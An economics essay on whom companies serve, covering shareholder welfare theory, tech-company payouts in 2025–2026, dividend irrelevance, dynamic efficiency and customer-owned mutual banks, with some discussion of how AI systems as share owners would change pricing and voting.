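In an online exchange about firms that AI systems might run, the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether today's firms aim to benefit their shareholders. He argued that they aim for a higher share price, and gave three examples of how this can hurt a shareholder. In the first, a company raises its share price by poisoning a shareholder who lives downwind of its smelter, or the society she lives in. In the second, a company makes its customers, including the shareholder, depend on it and then exploits them. In the third, a company gains a little by destroying a competitor whose shares she also owns. If the company gains 1 billion dollars in value and the competitor was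 worth 10 billion, a shareholder with a hundred-thousandth of each gains 10,000 dollars and loses 100,000.

How much this matters depends on how often it happens and on how much each person owns. Pollution law limits the first kind of harm and competition limits the second. A retired teacher with a few hundred dollars in a power company will lose more from high electricity bills than she gains in dividends, but the company's founder won't. Managers could address the third harm by maximizing the combined value of everything their shareholders own. But Hart and Zingales point out that firms run that way may exploit their joint monopoly power without any agreement between them. That would make the second harm worse and leave antitrust law with little to act on.

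Most of this wouldn't affect an AI owner, which doesn't breathe the fumes or buy the bread, so a higher share price is closer to a pure gain for an AI than for a person. The AI would still lose in the third example if it owned both companies.

### Shareholder welfare

Hart and Zingales accept Friedman's view that managers should do what the owners want, but dispute that the owners want only money. Many people pay extra for free-range chicken or for a car that pollutes less. Someone who would spend 100 dollars to prevent 120 dollars' worth of pollution damage would presumably want her company to do the same.

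Friedman's answer is that owners can do good with their own dividends. Hart and Zingales think this works for charity, because an owner can give as easily as the company can. They think it fails when the same act produces both the profit and the damage, and nobody can cheaply undo the damage. Their example is Walmart's sale of the high-capacity magazines that killers have used in mass shootings. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings may do more good by stopping the sales than by giving their dividends to a gun-control campaign.

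In their model, a company can earn 150 dollars and cause 60 dollars of pollution, or earn 100 dollars and cause none. The clean choice is better for society by 10 dollars. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight w, between 0 and 1, values the dirty choice at 150 − 60w and the clean one at 100, so she votes for the clean choice if w is above 5/6. The threshold is this high because the clean choice is only 10 dollars better. If the damage were 200 dollars, a weight just above a quarter would be enough.

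A company whose shareholders would vote for the clean choice can still end up dirty. Suppose the clean company is worth 100 dollars, and a bidder who cares only about money offers 110 and promises to buy out anyone who refuses, by force, at 105. A shareholder who expects the bid to fail should sell at 110 and buy her shares back at 100. One who expects it to succeed should also sell, since 110 is better than 105. She hardly feels responsible, because she knows her few shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome. Everybody sells, and the bidder gets a company that can earn 150 by choosing the dirty option.

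The reverse doesn't happen, because a buyer with a conscience would have to pay 150 for the dirty company and, after cleaning it up, would have one that earns 100. Hart and Zingales call the result an "amoral drift" of public companies. They add that American law has made this kind of bid difficult, and that companies can now usually force a shareholder vote before a takeover. They still expect some drift, because they think many directors and fund managers mistakenly believe the law obliges them to maximize share value.

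The drift depends on the moral assumption that people feel responsible for what they choose and not for what they fail to prevent. Hart and Zingales consider two alternatives. If people also felt guilty about harm they could have stopped, somebody who already owned a large stake in a dirty company might buy the rest to clean it up, but there would be few such people and many companies. If shareholders acted only on rules they'd want everyone to follow, and cared enough about the damage, they would refuse the bidder's offer. But Hart and Zingales note that such people would also never shirk or sell an overpriced car, and that most of economics would need rewriting.

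Competition can make shareholders more or less willing to vote for clean production. Suppose a dirty loaf costs 1 dollar to make, a clean one costs 2, and the firm can sell 100 loaves. At a price of 3 dollars, choosing clean means giving up 100 dollars of profit. If dirty competitors push the price down to 1.50, a clean firm would have to close, but its owners would give up only the 50 dollars that dirty bread would have earned. In the model, a lower price therefore makes shareholders more willing to vote for clean production. But they might also want to save the firm and its jobs, as Hart and Zingales acknowledge, which would make them less willing.

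Hart and Zingales's remedy is to let shareholders vote on broad questions of policy. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, reports a dramatic increase in shareholders pressing companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes at a possible cost to market value.

If a company maximizes market value, its shareholders' consciences have no effect on what it does. Such a company makes the same choices whether its owners are kind people or an AI system that cares only about money. Human ownership then changes who gets the profit but not how the firm earns it.

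### Owners who buy the product

*What Do Shareholders Want?*, a paper in *Management Science*, looks at prices. Suppose a cake costs 10 dollars to make and a 1% rise in price loses the firm 2% of its sales. The most profitable price is then 20 dollars, and say the firm sells 1,000 cakes at that price. If it cuts the price to 18.18 dollars, it will sell 1,210. Its profit falls by 100 dollars, from 10,000 to 9,900, while its customers gain 2,000 dollars, 20 times as much, partly from cheaper cakes and partly from cakes they wouldn't have bought before. Near the most profitable price, extra sales almost make up for a small price cut, so a shareholder who wants to help people will find it hard to do as much by giving away her dividends.

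Economists call the customers' gain *consumer surplus*, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. In the model, a firm maximizes profit plus λ times consumer surplus, where λ is the weight its owners put on a dollar for consumers compared with a dollar of profit. The best price p then satisfies

(p − c) / p = (1 − λ) / η

where c is the cost of making one more unit and η is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. The left side is the markup as a share of the price. At λ = 0 this is ordinary profit maximization, and at λ = 1 the firm sells at cost. In between, λ is roughly the fraction by which the firm should cut its markup. The cake price of 18.18 dollars corresponds to λ = 0.1. In a very competitive market the markup is already close to zero, so owners' wishes hardly affect the price.

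The weight an owner wants depends on three numbers:

λ = (γ + θ) / (α + θ)

Here γ is the person's share of the consumer surplus, α is their share of the firm, and θ is how much they care about other people's gains compared with their own. A selfish person, with θ = 0, has λ = 1 if they buy the same share of the product as they own of the firm. The top tenth of American earners own about 71% of stock and account for about 22% of consumption, so a selfish member of that group has a λ of 0.31. The median household owns so little stock that its selfish λ is about 6, which means it would give up all the profit for lower prices. But shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own, and the owner of the median share has a λ of 0.28.

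Altruism raises these figures greatly. A billionaire who owns a thousandth of all American shares and has a θ of 0.2 would want a λ of 0.995. This calculation assumes that owners care about all consumers' gains in full, however few shares they hold. Hart and Zingales instead assume that owners feel responsible only in proportion to their holding, which brings the results back close to the selfish case.

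A 2023 survey in the paper asked 436 Americans to vote as shareholders on whether to maximize profit or give up $1 million of profit for various gains to consumers. Only 7% always chose profit. The median λ was 0.44 overall and 0.27 among stock owners. The votes were hypothetical, and two less representative samples gave medians of 0.10 and 0.08. Participants also guessed that a λ of only about 0.02 would win a real shareholder vote. But even a weight of λ = 0.01 would give consumers about 200 times what it cost the firm, so human owners wouldn't need to be very generous to make a difference.

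For an AI owner with no interest in people, θ is zero. If it buys no bread, γ is also zero for the bakery chain, so λ is zero and it wants the full monopoly price. It would want low prices from a chipmaker it owned, because it would buy chips itself. A selfish human who owned the whole bakery chain would have a λ barely above zero, since one person eats very little of a chain's bread. Apart from kindness, human owners want low prices because many of them own and buy a little of everything.

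### When owners agree on market value

The best defense of maximizing market value is that owners with very different tastes can all agree on it. This defense rests on the Fisher separation theorem, named after the economist Irving Fisher. Suppose the chain can either pay its owners 100,000 dollars now or open a shop that will pay them 132,000 next year, and the interest rate is 10%. The shop is worth 120,000 today. An elderly owner who needs money now can vote for the shop, borrow 120,000 against next year's payment, and have 20,000 more than if the chain had paid out now. A young owner who wants to save also prefers the shop. Managers can pick the plan with the higher market value without knowing anything about either owner.

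Friesen (2026), in *The History of Shareholder-Centered Models in Finance*, traces how this result became the basis for running firms in shareholders' interests. Together with the cases Hart and Zingales list, his account suggests that owners will agree under conditions like these:

- They care only about what they can buy and how much leisure they have, and not about how the firm earns its money.
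- They can borrow and lend freely at the market rate.
- They can insure against any future event, so they don't depend on the firm's shares for protection.
- The firm is too small to affect the prices its owners pay or the wages they earn.
- Any harm it does is something that owners can undo as cheaply as the firm could avoid it, or that government has already dealt with.

The last two conditions fail in Drexler's first two examples. A General Motors shareholder who buys GM cars may want lower prices, and one who works for the company may want higher wages.

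When the conditions fail, shareholders have to vote, and majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one owner ranks low prices first, clean ovens second and profit third. Another ranks clean ovens, then profit, then low prices. A third ranks profit, then low prices, then clean ovens. If they hold equal numbers of shares, majorities prefer low prices to clean ovens, clean ovens to profit, and profit to low prices. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule meeting a few reasonable requirements can avoid problems of this kind in general. Hansmann sees an advantage in investor ownership because investors at least all want more money. Managers may also pass off their own preferences as ethics.

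Hart and Zingales concede that market value might be the best available objective if shareholders disagree enough, but say that nobody has shown that they do. Most people in the survey wanted some weight on consumers, so disagreement may be less of an obstacle than the theory suggests, at least on questions that broad. *What Do Shareholders Want?* responds to another common defense, that competition would eliminate firms with any other aim. It cites formal models in which profit maximizers are not necessarily the survivors, and points out that productivity varies so widely that an efficient firm can afford some generosity.

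An AI system that wants money meets the conditions for shareholder agreement more easily than a person does, because it doesn't breathe polluted air or buy groceries. People and AI systems could therefore own a company together and never disagree about maximizing its market value, even if they spent the proceeds on different things. They would disagree if the company let shareholders vote on prices or pollution. If people held 60% of the shares, they could vote for cheaper bread, but if their stake fell to 40%, AI owners with no use for bread could outvote them. In a company that only maximizes market value, the same shift in ownership would change who received the dividends but would have little direct effect on the price of bread.

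## Large technology companies: how profit does or does not reach households

A share gives its owner money to spend only if the company pays something out or somebody buys the share. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta (Facebook's parent) and Microsoft, which are all spending heavily on data centers for AI, made a combined profit of about $372 billion in 2025 and paid about $130 billion to their shareholders. Their boards controlled the rest, so human ownership had no direct effect on how the companies spent it.

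### What the companies earned, spent and paid

Capital spending is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. Free cash flow, as these companies use the term, is the cash their operations bring in minus capital spending. It is roughly what a company could pay its owners without borrowing, selling new shares or using up savings.

| Billions of dollars | Profit | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Dividends | Buybacks |
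|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2024 | 100.1 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 7.4 | 62.2 |
| Alphabet 2025 | 132.2 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 10.0 | 45.7 |
| Amazon 2024 | 59.2 | 77.7 | 38.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon 2025 | 77.7 | 128 | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta 2024 | 62.4 | 39.2 | 52.1 | 5.1 | 30.1 |
| Meta 2025 | 60.5 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 5.3 | 26.2 |
| Microsoft 2024 | 88.1 | 44.5 | 74.1 | 21.8 | 17.3 |
| Microsoft 2025 | 101.8 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 24.1 | 18.4 |

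Microsoft's financial year ends in June. Unlike Microsoft, Meta counts some payments on leased equipment as capital spending, so the rows are better for comparing figures within one company than between companies.

Between 2024 and 2025 the four companies raised capital spending by two thirds, from 214 to 356 billion dollars. Their profit grew by a fifth, but their payout to shareholders fell from 144 to 130 billion. Payouts fell at Alphabet and Meta, entirely because they bought back fewer shares. Alphabet bought none in December 2025, and Meta bought none in the last three months of that year (Meta, 2026). Both raised their dividends, which are much smaller than their buybacks. Microsoft spent more on data centers and also paid its shareholders slightly more, while Amazon had no payout to cut.

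Large technology companies had much less cash left for shareholders in 2026. In the first half of the year, Alphabet (2026) spent 80.6 billion dollars on property and equipment, about twice as much as a year earlier, and bought back no shares. Its free cash flow was 4.3 billion, which didn't cover dividends of 5.2 billion. In the third quarter it was minus 9.1 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of 42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, mainly because of investment in AI. Meta (2026) had 0.8 billion left in the second quarter after its operations brought in 31.9 billion.

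In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's shareholders as a group put money into the company, which sold about 62 billion dollars of new common and preferred stock and paid roughly 8 billion in dividends. When it announced the sales, Alphabet (2026) said it expected to use about 30 billion dollars of the proceeds for taxes due on shares it gives to employees, rather than for data centers.

Besides its spending on data centers, Alphabet spent 33.7 billion dollars on buying other companies in the first half of 2026. Much of the profit also wasn't cash. Of Alphabet's 216 billion dollars of pre-tax income in that half-year, 136 billion came from gains on securities it held. Amazon's second-quarter profit of 62.6 billion included a pre-tax gain of 53.4 billion, which Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) attributes primarily to its investments in the AI company Anthropic.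 A company can't pay such gains to anyone until it sells the shares or borrows against them. Even as a share of cash from operations, Alphabet's payout fell from 56% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 6% in the first half of 2026.

When a company keeps its profit, it holds back only the money that would reach households through its owners. What it spends on data centers can still reach people through wages, chip makers' profits or services that customers want.

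### Why the date of a dividend might not matter

Miller and Modigliani (1961) argued in *Dividend Policy, Growth, and the Valuation of Shares* that owners needn't care whether a company pays them now or later. They assumed that there are no taxes or trading costs, that everyone has the same information, and that the company has already settled its investment plans.

Suppose the bakery chain's existing shops are worth 1,000,000 dollars. It has also just earned 100,000 in cash, and it plans to spend 100,000 on a new shop that will be worth that much. If it uses the cash to build the shop, its owners hold a company worth 1,100,000. It could instead pay the cash out as a dividend and sell new shares for 100,000 to build the shop. The company would still be worth 1,100,000, but the new shareholders would own 100,000 of it. The original owners would have shares worth 1,000,000 and 100,000 in cash,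 the same total as if the company had kept the cash.

An owner who wants cash when the chain pays no dividend can sell some shares, and an owner who gets an unwanted dividend can buy some. In this world, the value of a company depends on what it earns and what it must invest:

V = Σₜ (Xₜ − Iₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

V is the value today, Xₜ is the cash the business earns in year t, Iₜ is what it invests that year, and r is the return investors could get elsewhere. The formula contains no dividend, but the company has to do something with Xₜ − Iₜ, the cash left after investment.

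DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2006) object in *The Irrelevance of the MM Dividend Irrelevance Theorem* that Miller and Modigliani's assumptions force a company to pay out all of its free cash flow in every period. The company may pay more than that and sell new shares to make up the difference, but it can't pay less. If managers can hold on to the cash, payout policy matters as much as investment policy does. A company could pick every worthwhile project and still be worth nothing to its owners if it never paid out the proceeds. Under the weaker result that remains, the timing of payouts doesn't matter so long as their present value equals that of the free cash flow.

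For example, a bakery chain starts with 1,000,000 dollars of capital, earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it. Investors could also earn 10% elsewhere. Eventually the chain closes and hands everything to its owners.

| Year in which the chain pays everything out | Amount paid, in dollars | Value today, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 million | 1 million |
| 30 | 17.4 million | 1 million |
| 100 | 13.8 billion | 1 million |
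| Never | 0 | 0 |

The owners lose nothing in present value if they wait a century to be paid, though the money would go to their heirs, but they lose everything if they are never paid. For the first 99 years, the accounts of the chains in the last two rows would look the same, since both chains grow by 10% a year and make a healthy profit.

Shares in the chain that never pays might still trade at a high price for a while. If each buyer expected to sell for 10% more a year later, everyone who sold in time would earn the normal return. But the price would have to grow by 10% a year for ever. If the chain started at a thousandth of all the wealth in the economy and other wealth grew by 4% a year, then after about 123 years the chain would have to be worth more than everything else combined. Investors who foresaw this would have no reason to buy in the first place.

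This gives human owners some protection, but only against companies that need to sell shares, because a company that plainly meant never to pay its shareholders would find it hard to sell them any. An owner with no wish to consume wouldn't mind the outcome in the last row either. Some writers on AI expect competition to favor firms that pay nobody.

### Getting cash by selling

Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment company, paid only one dividend in the six decades that Warren Buffett ran it. Buffett told shareholders who wanted an income to sell a few shares each year, and argued that they would often end up richer than if the company paid dividends. Many shareholders did well by doing this.

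A shareholder who sells on the stock exchange gets cash from the buyer, not from the company. If a retired teacher sells shares to a nurse who is saving for her own retirement, the teacher can buy groceries with money the nurse has chosen not to spend, but people as a group have no more cash than before. The nurse buys the shares because she expects a payout from the company someday, or expects to sell to somebody who does.

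Cash can reach people as a group from the corporate sector in two ways, one of which is payouts such as share buybacks. When Alphabet buys back its own shares, money leaves the company, although less than the headline figure. In 2025 it retired 240 million shares and issued 117 million new ones, mostly to employees as pay, so nearly half of the buyback offset new shares. Some sellers are funds, which may spend the proceeds on other shares, so the cash can circulate for years before anyone withdraws it to live on.

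The other way is to sell to a buyer that isn't a person. If an AI system with money of its own bought the teacher's shares, new cash would pass into human hands, but the AI system would receive every later dividend. People can sell each share this way only once, and afterwards they need to have put the money into something that lasts.

### Managers who would rather keep it

Companies can hold on to cash for good or bad reasons. Jensen described the problem in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Managers of a larger company have more power and usually more pay, so they have a reason to spend cash on expansion even when shareholders could earn more on it elsewhere.

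Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Prices rose sharply in the 1970s, and oil companies had a great deal of cash just when the industry should have been shrinking. Many kept exploring for oil at returns below their cost of capital. Others bought businesses they knew little about, as Mobil did with the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores.

Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital, which differs from the definition in the table above. If a company wastes 50 billion dollars on useless buildings, the free cash flow in its published accounts falls by 50 billion. Its free cash flow in Jensen's sense doesn't fall, because managers should have paid that money out. Alphabet's negative figure therefore doesn't show whether it has a free-cash-flow problem, which depends on what the data centers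 will earn.

The evidence so far is mixed. Amazon's cloud computing sales grew by 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Alphabet's doubled. Alphabet says that customers want more AI computing than it can supply. Investors were less sure. Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 10% in after-hours trading when it published its results. Amazon's fell by 7%, which D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, attributes partly to worry about how much cash it is burning.

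Jensen thought that debt could discipline managers because lenders can sue a company over a missed payment, while shareholders can't sue over a missed dividend. He also thought that fast-growing companies with good projects needed this discipline less, since they have to keep asking investors for money and investors can refuse. Alphabet is now in that position. Its long-term debt rose from 11 billion dollars at the end of 2024 to 98 billion in June 2026, and it now sells shares as well. This gives outsiders more opportunity to judge its plans than they had when it could pay for everything itself.

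Jensen's other remedy was the takeover, in which a bidder buys a wasteful company and pays out its cash. Neither a takeover nor an ordinary shareholder vote can do much at Alphabet, because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about 52.7% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg also has a majority of the votes at Meta. Alphabet's board has sole discretion over dividends, and the company warns investors that it may stop them at any time. Most of Alphabet's human owners therefore have a claim on its profit but almost no power to decide when they receive any. Page and Brin have that power, but their stake has made them wealthy enough that they have little need for the cash.

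### Who receives the payout

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* estimates who holds American shares. In recent years households have held roughly two fifths directly, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds about a quarter, foreigners a little under a fifth, and pension funds about a tenth. Insurers and others hold the rest. The Federal Reserve calculates the household figure by subtracting everyone else's holdings from the total, so it includes shares held by nonprofits and some hedge funds, as well as founders' shares in their own private companies. That is partly why it is higher than the 27% that Hart and Zingales gave for publicly traded shares.

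Rosenthal and Burke (2020), of the Tax Policy Center in Washington, regrouped such ownership data by who ultimately benefits. They put the foreign share at about 40% in 2019, which also includes holdings by American subsidiaries of foreign companies. Retirement accounts held about 30%, other accounts of American households about 25%, and nonprofits about 5%.

Nearly all of these chains of ownership end with people. A pension fund pays pensioners, a mutual fund belongs to its savers, and foreign shareholders are mostly people or governments investing for their citizens, as Norway does with its oil money. The *ultimate human share* is the fraction of distributed profit that reaches people once holdings between companies are traced to their final owners. It is probably above 90% for large American companies, and nonprofits are the main other recipients. Almost everything Alphabet pays out eventually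 reaches people, but it paid out only 3% of its profit in the first half of 2026.

Profits go mostly to a narrow group of households. About 58% of American families owned some stock in 2022, counting retirement accounts, but most of them owned little. In the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, which leave out workplace pensions, the wealthiest 10% of households hold close to 90% of stock and the poorer half hold around 1%. Alphabet's dividends for 2025 came to 83 cents a share, so a person with ten shares received $8.30, while Page and Brin together received about $630 million on their ten-vote shares.

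As a rough calculation, suppose a fifth of the 130 billion dollars the four companies paid out for 2025 went abroad and the other 104 billion went to American households in proportion to the stock they own.

| | Actual payout | If the companies had paid out all their profit |
|---|---|---|
| Average household in the wealthiest tenth | 7,000 dollars | 20,000 dollars |
| Average household in the poorer half | 16 dollars | 45 dollars |
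| Every household, if all had equal holdings | 790 dollars | 2,250 dollars |

The calculation understates what middle households receive, because workplace pensions are spread more evenly than other holdings. Even so, for a household in the poorer half, how shares are divided matters far more than how much profit companies pay out. Full payout would bring it another 29 dollars a year, whereas equal holdings would bring it hundreds even at the present payout. And 790 dollars is only about 1% of the median American household's annual income.

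### Do firms as a group pay out more than they take in?

A growing company can reasonably take in more from investors than it pays them for many years, as Amazon did when it was young. It would be stranger for all companies together to do so year after year. Abel, Mankiw and colleagues (1989) based a test on this idea in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency*.

A country can have too much capital. Machines wear out, and a growing economy needs more of them each year just to keep up. If a country has so many machines that maintaining and expanding the stock takes more than the stock earns, everyone could consume more, now and later, by investing less. Economists call such an economy *dynamically inefficient*.

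Economists usually checked whether an economy was efficient by comparing the rate of return on capital with the rate of growth. It is hard to know which return to use, since safe government bonds often pay less than the growth rate and shares usually pay more. Abel, Mankiw and colleagues instead compared everything that capital earns in a year, before any allowance for wear, with everything that the economy invests. If firms earn 30 and invest 20, 10 flows out to their owners, but if they invest 35, the owners have to put in 5. An economy is efficient if the outflow is always at least some fixed positive fraction of the capital's market value, and inefficient if owners always pay in on that scale. If money flows out in some years and in during others, the test is inconclusive.

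"Assessing Dynamic Efficiency" (Abel et al., 1989) found that capital earned more than the economy invested in every year from 1929 to 1985 in the United States, and in every year from 1960 to 1984 in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Firms as a group therefore paid out more to people than they took in from them, even during depression, war and large investment booms.

Geerolf challenged this in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, a working paper first circulated in 2013, using better data on self-employment income and land rent. A plumber's earnings are partly a wage and partly a return on his van and tools, and counting too much of them as capital income makes the outflow look too large. Land rent is not evidence that building more machines pays, because nobody produced the land. After correcting for both, Geerolf found that no advanced economy clearly passed the test. For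 most, the test was inconclusive, but Japan and South Korea failed outright, with investment above capital income throughout.

Part of Geerolf's correction may be unnecessary if the question is only whether owners receive anything. A shareholder can spend a dividend that comes from land rent or a monopoly as easily as one that comes from a new machine. Including rent and monopoly profits makes the figure a poor guide to whether a country has built up too much capital, but brings it closer to what owners can live on. The correction for self-employment income still applies, because a plumber's wage doesn't come from owning anything.

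Data center spending is far too small to reverse the American total on its own. Companies in the S&P 500 stock index paid out about 1.57 trillion dollars in dividends and buybacks in 2024, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft accounted for about 9% of it. If those four had paid nothing, the others would still have paid out more than 1.4 trillion dollars, before subtracting the new shares that companies issued.

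The test also counts all money that leaves firms, whoever receives it. It would detect that firms pay out nothing in the economy of Ely and Szentes, where machines end up making only machines. But an economy in which AI systems owned every share and spent large dividends on their own computing could easily pass.

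## Mutual banks, insurers and fund companies: firms owned by customers

Unlike Alphabet, a *mutual* company has no shareholders. Its customers hold the residual claim and receive most of their gain as cheaper mortgages, lower premiums or better savings rates. The company keeps most of the rest as reserves.

Mutuals are common in finance. American credit unions, which are all mutual, held 2.3 trillion dollars in assets at the end of 2024 (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025, *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*). The United States also had 547 thrifts, savings institutions that lend mainly for housing, and 388 were mutual. The British equivalent of a mutual thrift is a building society.

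### How the surplus reaches customers

According to the American Academy of Actuaries, policyholders at a mutual insurer usually elect the directors, can sue them for breach of duty, and receive whatever value remains if the company closes or converts to ordinary share ownership. They cannot sell these rights, which end when the policy does. A member who leaves a mutual bank takes her deposit but not her share of the reserves.

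Here are invented figures for two banks, each with 100 million dollars of loans funded by 100 million dollars of deposits.

| Millions of dollars a year | Investor-owned bank | Mutual bank |
|---|---|---|
| Interest from borrowers | 6.00 | 5.50 |
| Interest to savers | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Running costs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Left over | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The mutual's customers get 750,000 dollars through better rates, and the other 250,000 goes into reserves. Because a mutual's members as a group both own the bank and buy its services, even selfish members should want prices close to cost, as in *What Do Shareholders Want?* Borrowers and savers will still disagree about how to divide the gain.

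A mutual can't sell shares, so it needs to keep some of its profit to grow. American regulators count a credit union as well capitalized if its equity is at least 7% of its assets. A credit union at exactly 7% that adds 0.25% of its assets to equity each year can grow by only about 3.6% a year without falling below that line. To grow by 10%, it would have to keep 0.7% of its assets, which means charging borrowers more or paying savers less. A mutual therefore has difficulty offering very good prices while growing quickly.

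### Why customers wanted firms without shareholders

Hansmann's explanation of mutuals begins with customers who couldn't trust investor-owned firms. In the early 19th century, someone who bought life insurance might pay premiums for forty years before the company owed anything. Meanwhile, its shareholders could pay themselves large dividends, or put the premiums into risky investments and keep the gains. A worried policyholder couldn't easily leave, because a new policy costs more for someone who is older or ill. A mutual insurer had no shareholders who could profit at its policyholders' expense.

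Small savers had a similar problem, since they could not judge whether a bank was sound and no government insured their deposits. Philanthropists founded the first American mutual savings banks to give working people a safe place for their money. According to Balla and colleagues, the trustees chose their own successors. Depositors had a claim on the earnings and on the proceeds if the bank closed, but no vote, so these banks were nearly ownerless. Savings and loan associations began differently, as groups of people who pooled their savings to build houses for one another.

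Regulation and deposit insurance later solved much of the trust problem in another way. A depositor whose money the government guarantees has little reason to care who owns the bank, which may be why investor-owned firms took over much of the market. The remaining mutuals are useful for research because stock and mutual thrifts in the United States sell the same products under the same rules, so comparing them comes fairly close to isolating the effect of ownership.

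### Risk at American savings and loans

Suppose a thrift has 100 million dollars of insured deposits and 4 million dollars of its owners' capital. It can finance a property development that has an even chance of gaining 10 million or losing 12 million, for an average loss of 1 million. If the thrift has shareholders, they gain 10 million when the project succeeds but lose only their 4 million when it fails, because the deposit insurer pays the other 8 million. Their average gain is 3 million, so they should vote for the project even though it makes people as a whole poorer.

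In a mutual, the depositors are also the owners. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, argued that this removes the reason to gamble, because the same people hold both the claim to a fixed return and the claim to any winnings. He found that profits varied more at stock thrifts than at mutual ones from 1982 to 1988. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership then bought riskier assets, and their profits became more variable. In a companion case study, Esty followed two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One converted, adopted a riskier strategy and failed, but still paid large sums to its controlling shareholders.

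These comparisons don't show whether conversion caused the risk-taking, since managers who already planned to take risks may have converted to raise the capital they needed. Sharma (2022), in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard*, avoids this problem by comparing thrifts whose owners stayed the same while the rules changed. Until 1989 the federal insurer often kept failed savings and loans running with public money. The government then replaced it with an agency that could only sell or close them. Sharma compared how each kind of thrift's assets changed after 1989, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both kinds equally. Stock thrifts moved toward safe securities relative to mutual thrifts. She estimates that if rescues had remained possible, stock thrifts would have lent another $2.14 billion and held $4.5 billion less in securities. Mutual thrifts hardly changed, apparently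 because they hadn't been taking risks in the expectation of a rescue.

Balla and colleagues studied how 1,160 thrifts with less than 10 billion dollars in assets at the end of 2006 fared through the 2008 housing crash. By the end of 2013, 11.5% of the stock thrifts had failed, against 2.3% of the mutuals. Some of that gap comes from differences in capital, earnings and local house prices. After adjusting for these and for the kinds of loans each thrift had made, their model gives an average thrift a 2.5% chance of failure, which rises to 4.4% if every thrift is treated as stock-owned. This gap is much smaller, but the adjustment probably removes too much. Among loan types, lending to property developers best predicted failure, and stock thrifts had expanded it more during the boom. If they did so because of their ownership, adjusting for loan types hides part of ownership's effect.

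Balla and colleagues therefore also looked at choices made during the boom, from 2001 to 2006. Mutuals increased the share of their assets in construction and land loans by about 1.8 percentage points less than stock thrifts did, a large difference given that the typical thrift held only 3.6% of its assets in such loans. They also grew more slowly and used fewer deposits from brokers. Of the 1,344 thrifts in this sample, 221 disappeared before 2006, mostly through takeovers of stock thrifts, so the survivors might not be typical. When Balla and colleagues corrected for this, they no longer found a difference in a risk measure based on how steady a thrift's earnings were, but the differences in construction lending and growth remained.

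In *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management*, Schrand and Unal found that converting thrifts reduced their exposure to changes in interest rates. They argued that firms reduce risks that earn them nothing so that they can take more of the risks that earn a return. Jahera (2006) compared financial measures before and after conversion and found no significant changes.

Esty's explanation is also incomplete where deposits are insured. In the example above, a mutual's members could gain at the insurer's expense as easily as shareholders could, if they could get the 10 million dollars out. In practice the money would go into reserves that no member can sell, and the managers would risk their jobs without owning shares that rise if the gamble pays off. So mutuals may be cautious because their owners have little power, not because the owners want caution. Thrifts that combine the two forms offer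 a little evidence. Since 1987 a mutual thrift has been able to sell a minority of its shares to outsiders through a holding company that the depositors control. In 2006 the typical thrift with such outside shareholders had less capital and more construction loans than other mutuals, though only one of these 67 hybrids failed.

### What happened when British building societies converted

A 1986 law allowed British building societies to become ordinary banks with shares, a change called *demutualization*. Between 1989 and 2000, ten of the fifteen largest societies did so, taking about 80% of the industry's assets with them. Unlike many American conversions, these were mostly the choice of managers at profitable societies, and the members voted for them.

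Voting for conversion made financial sense for many members. While the conversions were under way, The Independent calculated that an average saver with 5,000 pounds might receive benefits worth 500 pounds from conversion. Nationwide, which stayed mutual, was offering savings rates a quarter of a point higher, worth 12.50 pounds a year on that balance, so the saver would need 40 years to earn as much by staying with a mutual. A borrower with a 30,000-pound mortgage had more to lose from conversion, because a similar cut in the mortgage rate would save 75 pounds a year. But most of the value of the windfalls came from reserves that earlier members had left behind.

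*The effect of UK building society conversion on pricing behaviour* (Heffernan, 2005) uses monthly savings and mortgage rates from 1995 to 2001. Societies that became banks paid savers permanently less and charged borrowers permanently more after they converted. They also offered proportionately more of what Heffernan calls "rip-offs" than the remaining societies did. Because the same institutions sold the same products before and after conversion, their size or location is unlikely to explain the difference.

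Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell, in *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*, compared all ten converts with mutuals and with established banks. They matched each convert to a mutual with a similar return on assets the year before conversion. Before conversion, the two groups were similar in most respects, and each had more than 93% of its lending in home mortgages. In the three years after conversion, the median convert earned 26% on its equity, against 14% for the mutuals. Part of that gap arose because the converts had less equity relative to their assets, so the same profit was a higher return on equity. The converts also got less of their funding from ordinary savers, about 69% compared with 75% before, and more from wholesale markets, where banks and other large investors lend to one another.

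None of the ten demutualised building societies survives as an independent company. Northern Rock, the best-known failure, had relied on borrowing from wholesale markets and was taken into state ownership in February 2008. Others were bought well before the crisis, Woolwich by Barclays in 2000 and Abbey National by Santander in 2004. Their loss of independence doesn't necessarily mean they did badly, because a bank with shares can be taken over while it is healthy, which usually can't happen to a mutual.

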